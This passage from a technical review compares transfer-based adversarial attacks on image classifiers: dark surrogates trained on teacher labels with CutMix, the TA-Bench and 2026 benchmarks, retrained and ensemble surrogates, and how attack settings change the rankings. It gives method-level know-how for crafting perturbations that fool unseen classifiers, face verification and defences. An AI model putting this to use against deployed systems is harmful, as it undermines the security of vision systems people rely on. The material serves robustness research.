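| MobileNetV2 → DenseNet-121 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 85.7 |

Teacher labels alone gain a negligible half a point on average, and adding CutMix gains another 22 points. The results have no error bars, but a difference of 17 to 26 points in every row is far larger than sampling error on 1,000 images.

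The ImageNet experiments used a harder set of nine targets: three Inception-type networks with standard training, three hardened ones, and three defences that clean or randomise the input or came from a 2017 competition. The attack took ten steps with a budget of 16/255 and combined momentum, input diversity, gradient smoothing and a further gradient transformation. The results below are for a ResNet-18 surrogate, with a ResNet-18 teacher in the last row.

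| Labels and augmentation | Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 | Average of nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, no augmentation | 81.7 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| Cutout, ordinary labels | 79.5 | 41.9 | 58.4 |
| Mixup, ordinary labels | 77.8 | 36.6 | 53.5 |
| CutMix, ordinary labels | 74.0 | 37.1 | 52.0 |
| CutMix, teacher labels | 92.4 | 63.0 | 78.3 |

In Yang and colleagues' charts, teacher labels without augmentation fall between the first and last rows. Cutout, Mixup and CutMix each improve on that result when the teacher labels the altered image. Mixing adds less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of ImageNet, where the teacher's output on unaltered images is already some way from a hard label.

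In face verification, where a system decides whether two photos show the same person, teacher labels and CutMix contribute about equally to attack success. Yang and colleagues trained a face classifier as the teacher and attacked four verification systems with a budget of 8/255. Against ArcFace, attacks that try to make one person look like another succeeded 60.6% of the time with hard labels, 69.9% with teacher labels, and 76.8% with both teacher labels and CutMix. Across all eight combinations of system and attack type, teacher labels alone added an average of 5.8 points and CutMix another 5.4. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, teacher labels help only when the training images are also changed.

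The dark surrogate also helps when the attack is stronger. With momentum as the attack's only addition, the ordinary ResNet-18 averages 40.0% on the nine ImageNet targets. Switching to the dark surrogate raises this to 57.7%, while keeping the ordinary surrogate and using the full attack raises it to 60.4%. Doing both gives 78.3%, a gain of 38.3 points, compared with 17.7 and 20.4 for the separate changes. Combining the separate gains on the odds scale predicts 75.7%, so these results show no sign of the overlap that SAM and JR had on CIFAR-10. An attacker with only a downloaded network still gains slightly more from improving the attack than from retraining.

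### Which teacher

Any network trained on the same classes can be the teacher. Yang and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three architectures on ImageNet, with CutMix and the full attack. The table shows success rates averaged over the nine targets.

| Surrogate | Hard labels | ResNet-18 teacher | DenseNet-121 teacher | MobileNetV2 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
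| DenseNet-121 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 50.9 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

Every teacher helps every surrogate, but the choice of teacher makes a difference of 10 to 13 points. In four of the six pairings across architectures, the surrogate does better than with a teacher of its own architecture. A model's own ability to transfer is a poor guide to how well it teaches. MobileNetV2 is by far the weakest ordinary surrogate of the three, yet it is a better teacher than DenseNet-121 for all of them. Yang and colleagues leave open what makes a good teacher, and recommend the surrogate's own architecture as a simple default.

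They also tried a ResNet-18 teacher adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget of 0.1. Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 46.2% of the time when crafted on this teacher and 63.1% when crafted on a dark surrogate trained on its labels. Across the target models, the gains ranged from 6.9 to 18.1 percentage points. Training the student takes about as much computation as one standard training run, while adversarially training the teacher takes about as much as eleven. The comparison doesn't include a dark surrogate with an ordinary teacher, so it doesn't show how much the teacher's robustness added.

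### Keeping some of the true label

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The training target often keeps a share of the hard label in case the teacher is wrong. An earlier transfer attack did this with several teachers because the student was expected to imitate an ensemble. Yang and colleagues varied the hard label's share on ImageNet, using a single ResNet-18 teacher and no augmentation. Attack success rose steadily as the share shrank and was highest at zero. They did not test the earlier method as designed, with several teachers.

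Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, claim the opposite. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 from two teachers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet, either alternating between them every four epochs or matching both at once. They attacked a single GoogLeNet target. They conclude that including the hard label "significantly" improves transfer, but their tables don't support this. Under PGD, using a 30% share of the hard label beat using none in two of eight comparisons, tied in two and lost in four, and no difference was larger than 3 points. Their perturbations were also larger than the other studies allow, which left most success rates between 85% and 95%. The experiment has no ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, so it doesn't show that the teachers helped.

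### Why the labels reverse the effect of CutMix

The ImageNet ablation agrees with the studies that found Mixup and CutMix lower transfer, but changing only the labels on the CutMix images raised the average from 52.0% to 78.3%. The drop in transfer therefore comes from the labeling rule, not the pasted images.

How the teacher's labels affect the surrogate is a matter of conjecture. Yang and colleagues credit the information the labels carry about similar classes. The evidence doesn't fit the simpler idea that softer labels improve transfer. In ordinary CutMix, the larger of the two label probabilities is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so it averages 0.75. The teacher stayed close to certain on roughly 60% of the CutMix images, so its labels are often harder than the ordinary CutMix labels, which damage transfer. Label smoothing also hurts transfer, and when Pradhan and colleagues softened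 the teacher's probabilities by dividing its logits by 5, their students transferred worse under PGD in all eight comparisons.

Copying the teacher can't be the whole explanation either. A ResNet-18 that only reproduced its ResNet-18 teacher would transfer at about the teacher's rate of 60.4%, but the student reaches 78.3%. The gain also doesn't require features from a second class, because Cutout adds none and still helps.

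Zhang and colleagues found that the tricks that alter labels reduced gradient similarity the most on CIFAR-10. A teacher's labels come from a network trained on unaltered data, as the target usually is, so another possibility is that they keep the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's while the altered images add smoothness. Yang and colleagues measured neither gradient similarity nor smoothness. Computing both for four surrogates, trained with hard or teacher labels and with or without CutMix, could test this.

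### Later tests

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a dark surrogate averages a 56.3% attack success rate against the twelve models other than the ResNet-50, compared with 33.1% for the momentum attack from an ordinary ResNet-50. The gain is large on VGG-16 (57.9% to 96.5%), smaller on ViT (14.5% to 28.4%) and only 4.4 points on the adversarially trained target. The dark surrogate is a separately trained network, so differences other than the labels and mixing may explain part of the gap.

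In *RaPA* (2025), Su, Li and colleagues tested it on a harder task, using targeted attacks from a ResNet-50 on five vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. The perturbation budget was 16/255. Their own method needs no training and randomly removes about 5% of the weights in some of the surrogate's layers at each gradient computation.

| Surrogate training | Without random removal | With random removal |
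|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 45.0 |
| Dark surrogate | 20.6 | 58.3 |
| Sharpness-aware self-distillation | 42.2 | 51.6 |

Random removal on an ordinary network beats either retrained surrogate without random removal. Combining the methods helps further, as the dark surrogate still adds 13.3 points when the attack includes random removal. Self-distillation, in which the network learns from a teacher of its own kind while an optimiser flattens the loss, is twice as good as the dark surrogate without random removal but 6.7 points worse with it. Part of that reversal may come from the set-up, because Su and colleagues dropped the self-distillation method's weight rescaling when they added random removal.

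*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), a later study of radar images of military vehicles, casts doubt on whether the mixing is always needed. The attacker trains surrogates on simulated images, while the targets are trained on real ones. The researchers chose each method's settings by testing on six other networks, also trained on simulated images. For the dark surrogate, they chose teacher labels without mixing on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and with Mixup on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Under PGD at 16/255, average success over the targets rose from 25.0% to 31.3% for ResNet-18, from 17.6% to 28.9% for ResNet-34 and from 39.0% to 42.0% for ConvNeXt.

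The explanation Yang and colleagues gave for CIFAR-10 doesn't easily account for the two ResNet gains. The ordinary surrogates classify more than 99.9% of the simulated images correctly, so a teacher trained on the same images probably gives labels close to hard ones, and teacher labels alone should have had little effect. The data set has only 1,345 simulated images, and the study doesn't compare scores with and without mixing, so it can't show how much mixing would have helped or hurt.

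## Retrained surrogates and attack algorithms in two large benchmarks

The ranking of the dark and self-distilled surrogates reversed when Su and colleagues changed the attack. Two benchmarks show how common such reversals are, because each tests retrained surrogates and improved attack algorithms under its own fixed protocol. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, which implements more than 30 attacks and covers 25 ImageNet classifiers. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues has more attacks and fewer targets, and its protocol differs from TA-Bench's in almost every setting.

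| | TA-Bench | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Ten networks, but only ResNet-50 for retrained surrogates | Mostly ResNet-50 |
| Targets | The other nine networks, plus 15 more | Eight standard networks and five defences |
| Images | 5,000, all correctly classified by every target | 1,000 |
| Budget | 8/255, with a repeat at 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 100 | 10, or 300 for targeted attacks |
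| Shared back-end | Plain loop, then a tuned mix of five techniques | Momentum |
| Measure | Target accuracy under attack | Success rate |

### How TA-Bench scores an attack

The ten main networks are five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, Swin-B and BEiT-B), and Mixer-B, which consists almost entirely of fully connected layers. Each serves in turn as the surrogate s, and the other nine are the targets. The score is the average accuracy of the targets on X_s, the adversarial examples made on s:

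$$A(s) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t \neq s} \mathrm{acc}_t(X_s)$$

A strong attack gives a low A. For each method, Li and colleagues report A for every surrogate, the mean over the ten surrogates, the lowest A (the attacker's best case) and the highest (the worst case). They chose accuracy because a proper success rate counts only images that every target classifies correctly, so adding a target later would change the set of images. For the main results, all the targets classify all 5,000 clean images correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus A.

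The mean over surrogates shows whether a method works broadly. An attacker who can download any of the ten networks would care more about the lowest A.

### The target's own pre-processing

Image classifiers usually preprocess their input in a fixed way. The standard preprocessing for a ResNet-50 resizes the image to 256 pixels a side and then crops it to the central 224. Li and colleagues found that many earlier studies fed adversarial examples straight into the target model or only resized them. Skipping these steps favours the attacker, because resizing and cropping disturb a pattern computed for exact pixel positions.

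With the plain loop and a ResNet-50 surrogate, they found that the targets' average accuracy under attack was 86.16% without their own pre-processing and 87.79% with it. Pre-processing therefore cut the attack's success rate from 13.84% to 12.21%, or by about one success in eight. It also lowered the success rate with other surrogates and attacks. Since the attacker doesn't know the target's pre-processing routine, they suggest resizing images to the surrogate's usual input size without cropping.

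### Searching for the strongest back-end

Most papers test a new method by adding it to the plain iterative attack or to momentum. Li and colleagues instead searched for the best combination of optimiser and input transformations, trying each combination on all ten surrogates. Every combination computed the gradient on one altered copy of the image per step, to keep the amount of computation equal.

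The winner combines five techniques:

- uniform random noise added to the image, up to the size of the attack budget;
- patch dropping, which divides the perturbation into 16 × 16 patches and removes a random half of them at each step;
- input diversity;
- random shifts of up to three pixels;
- a variant of momentum that uses the previous step's gradient to look ahead.

The combination lowered the mean accuracy over surrogates from 91.58% under the plain loop to 42.42%, which raised the mean success rate from 8.4% to 57.6%. Momentum alone lowered mean accuracy to 87.64%. The type of momentum hardly matters within the combination, as the three variants tested gave 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%.

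Adding more transformations usually strengthened the attack, with two exceptions. Adding random rescaling of the image's brightness values weakened it, raising mean accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix, which blends in a little of another image, raised accuracy to 44.11%. Both techniques had improved attacks in their original papers. Li and colleagues suggest that patch dropping and these two together alter the image so much that it no longer resembles the surrogate's training data. They used each technique's default settings, so a milder version might still help.

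The averages also hide opposite effects on different surrogates. The table gives A in per cent, and lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The mean in the last column comes from the detailed results and differs slightly from the 43.12% in the main text.

| Surrogate | Plain loop | Best back-end | Best back-end with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| VGG-19 | 91.2 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
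| Inception v3 | 93.7 | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.5 | 53.0 | 44.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.3 | 33.6 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B | 90.3 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| DeiT-B | 90.3 | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| BEiT-B | 89.6 | 33.7 | 35.9 |
| Swin-B | 94.8 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| Mixer-B | 94.4 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Mean | 91.6 | 42.4 | 43.3 |

Rescaling lowers the ResNet-50 surrogate's score by 7 points and raises the EfficientNetV2-M surrogate's by 9. The strongest of the ten surrogates is ResNet-50 under the plain loop but ViT-B under the best back-end.

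### Four ways to retrain a ResNet-50

TA-Bench includes four methods that train or fine-tune the surrogate: LGV, RFA (the little-robustness recipe of Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon), DRA and Bayesian fine-tuning.

DRA ("distribution relevant attack") fine-tunes the surrogate so that its input gradient follows the distribution of real images. Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct class and p_D(x|y) the density of real images of that class. Fine-tuning minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the distance between two gradients:

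$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x \mid y) \big\rVert$$

The ordinary loss is −log p_θ(y|x), so an attack that increases the loss lowers p_θ(y|x). After fine-tuning, the same step also moves the image towards regions where real images of its class are rare. A target model trained on similar images had few training examples in those regions, whatever its architecture, so it should be more likely to misclassify the image.

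Bayesian fine-tuning comes from the same research group as TA-Bench. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replace the surrogate's single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, p(w | D), where D is the training data. The attack then looks for a perturbation δ that raises the average loss over this distribution:

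$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\ell(f_w(x+\delta), y)\big] \;\approx\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(f_{w_m}(x+\delta), y)$$

The exact distribution cannot be computed for a large network, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian and draws M sets of weights from that. One fine-tuning run is enough to produce as many networks as the attacker wants. Like LGV, the method aims to attack many related networks with little more compute than one requires. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), extends the formulation so that it amounts to attacking infinitely many surrogates with input augmentation, which combines a training-side and an attack-side idea in one objective.

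In TA-Bench, both LGV and Bayesian fine-tuning used a single network at each step. All four retrained surrogates therefore needed the same amount of compute during the attack as an ordinary ResNet-50, although they took more compute to prepare.

### The ranking reverses under the stronger attack

The table shows the targets' average accuracy (%) at 8/255 under attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 and from the four retrained ones. The 15 additional targets are seven convolutional networks and eight vision transformers, many of them larger than the main ten.

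| Targets | Attack | Standard | RFA | DRA | LGV | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine main | Plain loop | 87.8 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 74.8 | 63.4 |
| Nine main | Best back-end | 35.7 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 31.8 | 27.1 |
| 15 further | Plain loop | 90.0 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| 15 further | Best back-end | 52.4 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 47.1 |

Under the plain loop, every retrained surrogate beats the ordinary one by a wide margin, and RFA and DRA are far ahead of the other two. A paper that proposed RFA or DRA and tested it only with the plain loop could report a gain of about 40 points. Under the best back-end, both are worse than the ordinary ResNet-50, RFA by 7.3 points and DRA by 15.4, while Bayesian fine-tuning comes first and LGV second.

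RFA multiplies the standard surrogate's odds of success by 8.0 under the plain loop and by 0.7 under the best back-end. The factors are 7.6 and 0.5 for DRA, 2.4 and 1.2 for LGV, and 4.2 and 1.5 for Bayesian fine-tuning. All four lose most or all of their advantage under the back-end. The back-end still works better with Bayesian fine-tuning or LGV than with the standard surrogate, but it works worse with RFA or DRA. DRA also does slightly worse with the back-end than with the plain loop.

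In TA-Bench, improving the attack algorithm helps more than retraining the surrogate. Switching to the best back-end with an ordinary ResNet-50 lowers the targets' accuracy by 52 points, while switching to an RFA surrogate with the plain loop lowers it by 40. Adding Bayesian fine-tuning to the best back-end lowers accuracy by another 8.6 points, but by only 5.3 on the 15 further targets. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the better-trained surrogate with the plain loop beat the ordinary one with momentum and input diversity. TA-Bench's larger images, more varied targets or stronger set of transformations could explain the difference.

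Li and colleagues do not explain why RFA and DRA respond so badly. One possibility is that input transformations mainly remove gradient details specific to the surrogate, and an adversarially trained network has fewer of them. That would explain a small gain from the back-end, but not DRA's loss. Another possibility is that the back-end weakens the attack by dropping half the perturbation and adding noise at every step. Against a network that resists small perturbations, the attack may need the whole perturbation budget to make progress.

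The results at 16/255 fit the second explanation. With the best back-end, accuracy under attack is 15.3% for the ordinary surrogate, 9.7% for RFA, 14.7% for DRA and 10.9% for LGV. RFA goes from 7 points worse than the ordinary surrogate at 8/255 to nearly 6 points better at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, SAM with IR likewise went from interfering to stacking as the budget grew. Bayesian fine-tuning still ranks first at 16/255. RFA's training budget may also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the best training budget depends on the attack budget, and TA-Bench used each method's published network without retraining it for 8/255.

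The back-end matters in the same way for perturbations limited by Euclidean length. With a limit of 5, RFA beats the ordinary surrogate by 21 points under the plain loop (67.2% against 88.2%, where lower is better) but loses to it by about 15 under the best back-end (57.8% against 43.1%).

Adversarially trained targets are the exception. DRA and RFA, the least effective surrogates against ordinary targets, are the most effective against these. On three such targets, attacks with the best back-end leave accuracy at 94.2% from the ordinary surrogate, 93.0% from the Bayesian one, 88.3% from DRA and 86.4% from RFA. No attack succeeds often, though, and these targets probably make some of the same errors on clean images.

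The researchers who ran the benchmark also invented its best retrained surrogate, which is a reason for some caution. But they took all four surrogates from the methods' public code, and the ranking holds on the 15 targets that played no part in their tuning. Their method's lead is also smaller in the benchmark than in its original paper. That paper's abstract claims an average gain of about 19 points on ImageNet over the best recent methods, while in TA-Bench the lead over LGV is 11.4 points with the plain loop and 4.7 with the best back-end. The two comparisons use different protocols, so the figures don't contradict each other.

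### How the ranking moves with the surrogate's architecture

All four retrained surrogates are ResNet-50s because the methods' own code uses that network, and Li and colleagues leave other architectures to future work. TA-Bench therefore can't show whether Bayesian fine-tuning would still beat adversarial training on a transformer. It does show large shifts between architectures for methods that keep the surrogate's weights and change how the attack computes the gradient.

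LinBP, for example, computes the gradient as if some of the network's activation functions were linear. Added to the best back-end, it makes ConvNeXt-B one of the strongest surrogates in the benchmark, lowering target accuracy from 33.6% to 18.8%. On EfficientNetV2-M, it makes the attack almost ineffective, raising target accuracy from 53.0% to 90.1%. Testing LinBP on only one of these networks would therefore be misleading.

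The choice of back-end also changes these rankings. NAA, which attacks the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's output, is the best gradient method under the plain loop, lowering mean accuracy to 72.7%, compared with 91.6% for the loop alone. Under the best back-end it has no advantage (42.6% against 42.4%). Even under the plain loop, a related method, FIA, beats it on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the older networks researchers most often use as surrogates.

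The choice of targets can reverse a comparison between surrogates. Li and colleagues attacked from ResNet-50 and ViT-B with the skip gradient method and the best back-end. ResNet-50 was the far better surrogate against VGG-19 and Inception v3, leaving them with 2.7% and 7.9% accuracy, compared with 28.3% and 36.4% for ViT-B. Over all nine targets, however, ViT-B was better, leaving 28.8% accuracy compared with 32.0% for ResNet-50. The hardest target for ViT-B kept 37.2% accuracy, while the hardest for ResNet-50 kept 48.3%. Transfer from the transformer to convolutional networks was easier than transfer in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues started from the opposite observation that transformers are poor surrogates for convolutional networks. The results from the plain loop in TA-Bench partly support them, since ResNet-50 beat all four transformers there.

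Three of the transformers, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, have the same architecture but were trained differently by their developers. With the best back-end alone, their scores are within 4 points of each other. Adding the self-ensemble method, which treats the transformer's intermediate layers as extra classifiers, strengthens the attack for two of these surrogates. It lowers the score from 36.6% to 18.6% with DeiT-B, the lowest in the main comparison, and from 33.7% to 24.7% with BEiT-B. With ViT-B it weakens the attack, raising the score from 32.7% to 35.9%. The benefit of this method therefore depends on how the surrogate was trained, but the three training recipes differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

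### Where retrained surrogates rank in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into six categories and compare methods within each. The table gives the best untargeted attack in each category, by average success rate over all 13 models.

| Category | What the methods change | Best attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | How the attack accumulates and follows gradients | MEF | 77.5 |
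| Input transformation | The image before each gradient computation | OPS | 91.2 |
| Advanced objective | The loss, often by attacking internal features | BFA | 71.6 |
| Generation-based | A trained network produces the perturbation | LTP | 75.1 |
| Model-related | The surrogate's weights, or how signals pass through it | DRA | 86.4 |
| Ensemble-based | The attack uses several networks | Bayesian fine-tuning | 74.1 |

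The 13 models are ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2, Inception-v3, four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained network, three methods that try to clean the image before classifying it, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.

Retrained surrogates don't have their own category. They appear among the model-related attacks, which also include methods that only change the backward pass, and among the ensemble attacks. A retrained surrogate ranks first in both categories. The table below lists the retrained surrogates, with momentum as the attack unless noted. The last column, calculated from the published results, averages results on the four transformers and five defences. It excludes the four convolutional networks, some or all of which served as surrogates.

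| Surrogate | How it differs from an ordinary network | All 13 models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | | 38.3 | 27.7 |
| QAA | Simulates low-precision arithmetic | 46.8 | 31.2 |
| MTA | Learns to produce examples that fool pretrained networks | 47.0 | 33.5 |
| AGS | Trains on adversarial examples with a contrastive loss | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| LGV | Snapshots at a high learning rate | 58.8 | 44.4 |
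| Dark surrogate | Teacher labels with CutMix | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Model alignment | Fine-tunes to agree with a second network | 66.1 | 54.6 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | Samples from a distribution over weights | 74.1 | 63.0 |
| AWT | Adjusts the weights during the attack | 74.4 | 66.7 |
| DRA | Matches gradients to the data distribution | 86.4 | 82.2 |

All of these surrogates beat the ordinary ResNet-50, but the gains on the nine models range from 3.5 to 54.5 points. Methods that leave the weights unchanged can outperform retraining. BPA, which replaces the derivatives of some layers with smoother ones during the backward pass, averages 66.5% over all 13 models and beats six of the nine retrained or adjusted surrogates.

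DRA's lead is largest against the defences. It succeeds against the adversarially trained network 70.8% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the ordinary surrogate, and most of that 40.6% probably comes from images the network misclassifies even without an attack. Against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, DRA succeeds 75.3% of the time and the ordinary surrogate 13.3%.

DRA is first in one benchmark and last in the main TA-Bench comparison, probably because the protocols differ. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and only momentum as the back-end, which is close to the TA-Bench setting where DRA does best. In TA-Bench, with the plain loop at 16/255, DRA has a success rate of 86.6% and the ordinary ResNet-50 has 23.0%. With the best back-end, the rates are 85.3% and 84.7%. If the same happened in the 2026 benchmark, DRA would lose most of its lead over an ordinary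 surrogate on ordinary targets. It might keep its lead on the defences, where it also did well in TA-Bench.

Comparing the best methods from different categories can mislead. OPS, which needs no retraining, beats DRA by 91.2% to 86.4%, but the two methods do different jobs and an attacker could use both. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing across categories and don't test combinations. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and perturbed copies, and they do not compare its computation with that of the other methods. The model-related and ensemble attacks were tested with a fixed momentum back-end, so it is unclear how much of each gain a better back-end would provide on its own.

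### Plain averaging over several networks

An attacker with no training data can download several ordinary networks and attack their average. In the 2026 benchmark, this plain ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3 averages 66.8%. Methods that appeared later and aimed to improve on it mostly do not:

| Ensemble attack | What it adds | All 13 models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
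| Plain average | | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| SVRE | Corrects for the variance between networks' gradients | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| SMER | Learns the networks' weights in the average | 65.3 | 51.7 |
| AdaEA | Adapts the weights and reduces gradient conflicts | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| CWA | Seeks flat regions where the networks' optima are close | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| Ghost Networks | Randomly alters a network to make variants | 43.9 | 30.1 |

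AdaEA's lead of 0.3 points over the plain average is too small to matter with 1,000 images, and the other four do worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is "suboptimal" and that adaptive methods outperform it, but their own results for these attacks do not support this. Only Bayesian fine-tuning is clearly ahead of the plain average.

The comparison with Ghost Networks is probably unequal. The benchmark describes every ensemble attack as using all four convolutional networks, including Inception-v3. But Ghost Networks fools Inception-v3 only 51.6% of the time and LGV 80.6%, while the other attacks all reach at least 96%, as expected when the target is also a surrogate. Ghost Networks and LGV create variants of one network, so their low rates suggest that they used only variants of ResNet-50 as surrogates. If so, the 23-point gap mostly reflects the advantage of four architectures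 over one.

On the nine models, the plain ensemble beats the dark surrogate and LGV by 6 to 8 points without any training, though it needs four gradients per step. Model alignment does slightly better than the ensemble, and Bayesian fine-tuning, AWT and DRA do much better.

The results are very different for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The plain ensemble averages 26.2% over the 13 models but only 0.3% over the nine it did not attack directly. On the same nine, SASD-WS, the sharpness-aware self-distillation method that Su and colleagues tested, averages 25.5% and Bayesian fine-tuning 24.5%. A better surrogate therefore helps far more than a simple ensemble in targeted attacks. Attack-side methods also do well. L2T, which searches for the best input transformations at each step, averages 43.0% from a single ordinary ResNet-50.

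### Faults in the comparisons

According to the 2026 benchmark, the developers of torchvision, the library from which many researchers download pretrained networks, have replaced their ResNet weights with versions trained with stronger data augmentation. The new networks are more robust, and Wang and colleagues recommend using them. Two studies that both report "a ResNet-50 surrogate" may therefore have used networks with different training recipes. Zhang and colleagues found that strong augmentation usually makes a worse surrogate, so a retrained surrogate could appear to gain only because the ordinary one it is compared with got worse. Another problem is that some studies never save their adversarial examples as image files. Saving rounds each colour value to a whole number, and an attack on a real system would have to survive that rounding.

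Of the other faults Suya and colleagues list, the most important is that many papers compare their method with one designed for an attacker who knows less. For example, one paper proposed an attack that used four surrogate networks together with queries to the target, and compared it with Square Attack, which has no surrogates. The new attack needed 1,242 queries on average and Square Attack 2,317. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four networks, by first trying ordinary transfer and querying only for the images that failed, it needed 117.

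Comparisons between retrained and downloaded surrogates are also uneven, because only retraining needs data like the target's. An ordinary ResNet-50 is the right baseline for an attacker without such data. For an attacker who has it, a fairer baseline would use the same amount of computation for something simple, such as training a few ordinary networks and attacking them together. Neither benchmark includes a baseline of this kind.

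Comparing attacks at equal step counts can also be unfair. When Suya and colleagues compared them by running time, the ranking changed. In targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, momentum with input diversity did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but it ran almost twice as fast and did better in the same amount of time. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with three methods, VT, IR and TAIG, which average many gradients at each step (20 for VT). The simple loop beat all three when it was given the same kind of random transformation and the same number of gradients. Li and colleagues concluded that the averaging had probably produced most of the published gains.

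Both benchmarks fix the number of steps, one at ten and the other at 100, but the best number can depend on the target. Suya and colleagues found that attacks usually fool the surrogate almost at once, while success on the target keeps rising long afterwards, so stopping as soon as the surrogate is fooled misses much of that gain. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, however, success peaked at about ten steps even though the loss on the surrogate kept rising, so an attacker who sees only the surrogate cannot tell whether more steps will help.

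Suya and colleagues base their call for harder tests on their own measurements. Almost every attack approached 100% success against standard targets when the budget was large enough, but halving the budget to 8/255 brought many below 60%. Against an adversarially trained target, the best and worst attacks were about 30 points apart. In TA-Bench, the gaps between surrogates also shrink as the budget grows. With the best back-end, success rates for the ordinary, RFA, DRA and LGV surrogates span 19 points at 8/255 and 6 points at 16/255, the only budget in the 2026 benchmark.

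## Attack settings tuned with the surrogate left unchanged

Most published comparisons of transfer attacks keep the attack's settings at their usual values. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) measured how much these settings matter. (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who compared training tricks on CIFAR-10, are a different group.) All of the paper's tricks change the attack and leave the surrogate's training alone. The experiments used ready-made ImageNet networks throughout, so an attacker can get these gains without training a model.

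The main surrogate was a VGG-16. The adversarial examples were made from 10,000 ImageNet images, ten per class, with a budget of 16/255, and the success rate was averaged over several networks, including two vision transformers. The paper mentions seven targets but lists only six networks besides VGG-16. If the average includes VGG-16, the average rate on the other six is lower than the figures below.

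### Default settings and best settings

The usual settings are ten steps, a step size of a tenth of the budget, and a momentum decay factor of 1. Zhang, Yao and Wang trace the ten steps to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced momentum into these attacks. They varied the number of steps from 1 to 20, the step size from 0.8 to 1.2 times its usual value, and the decay factor from 0 to 2. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

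| Attack | What it adds to the plain loop | Default | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing | 36.1 | 51.6 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| NI-FGSM | Momentum with a look-ahead | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| PI-FGSM | Spreads the part of a step that exceeds the budget to nearby pixels | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| GIMI-FGSM | Momentum that starts from a few trial steps | 60.7 | 61.7 |
| EMI-FGSM | Averages gradients along the previous direction | 65.0 | 67.1 |
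| VMI-FGSM | Corrects each gradient using 20 nearby images | 69.5 | 73.8 |

Tuning raises the plain loop by 15.5 points, the variance-tuned VMI-FGSM by 4.3, and the other five attacks by 0.8 to 2.1, without changing the order of the seven. At the default settings, momentum beats the plain loop by 19.5 points. With both tuned, it leads by only 5.1, so about three quarters of its lead at the default settings came from running the plain loop for too long.

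A new method can look good in the same way. If it reaches 48% and its developers compare it with the plain loop at ten steps, they would report a gain of 12 points, even though the plain loop does better than 48% with the right settings.

The plain loop works best with very few steps. Zhang, Yao and Wang argue that this is because gradients close to the clean image transfer better. Step size may also contribute, because their loop divides the budget by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With a budget of 16/255, a pixel that moves up in seven steps out of ten and down in three ends up only 6.4/255 from its original value, while a one-step attack moves every pixel by the full 16/255. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the one-step attack had an average success rate of 28.7% on the 12 models other than the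 surrogate, compared with 21.7% for the ten-step loop.

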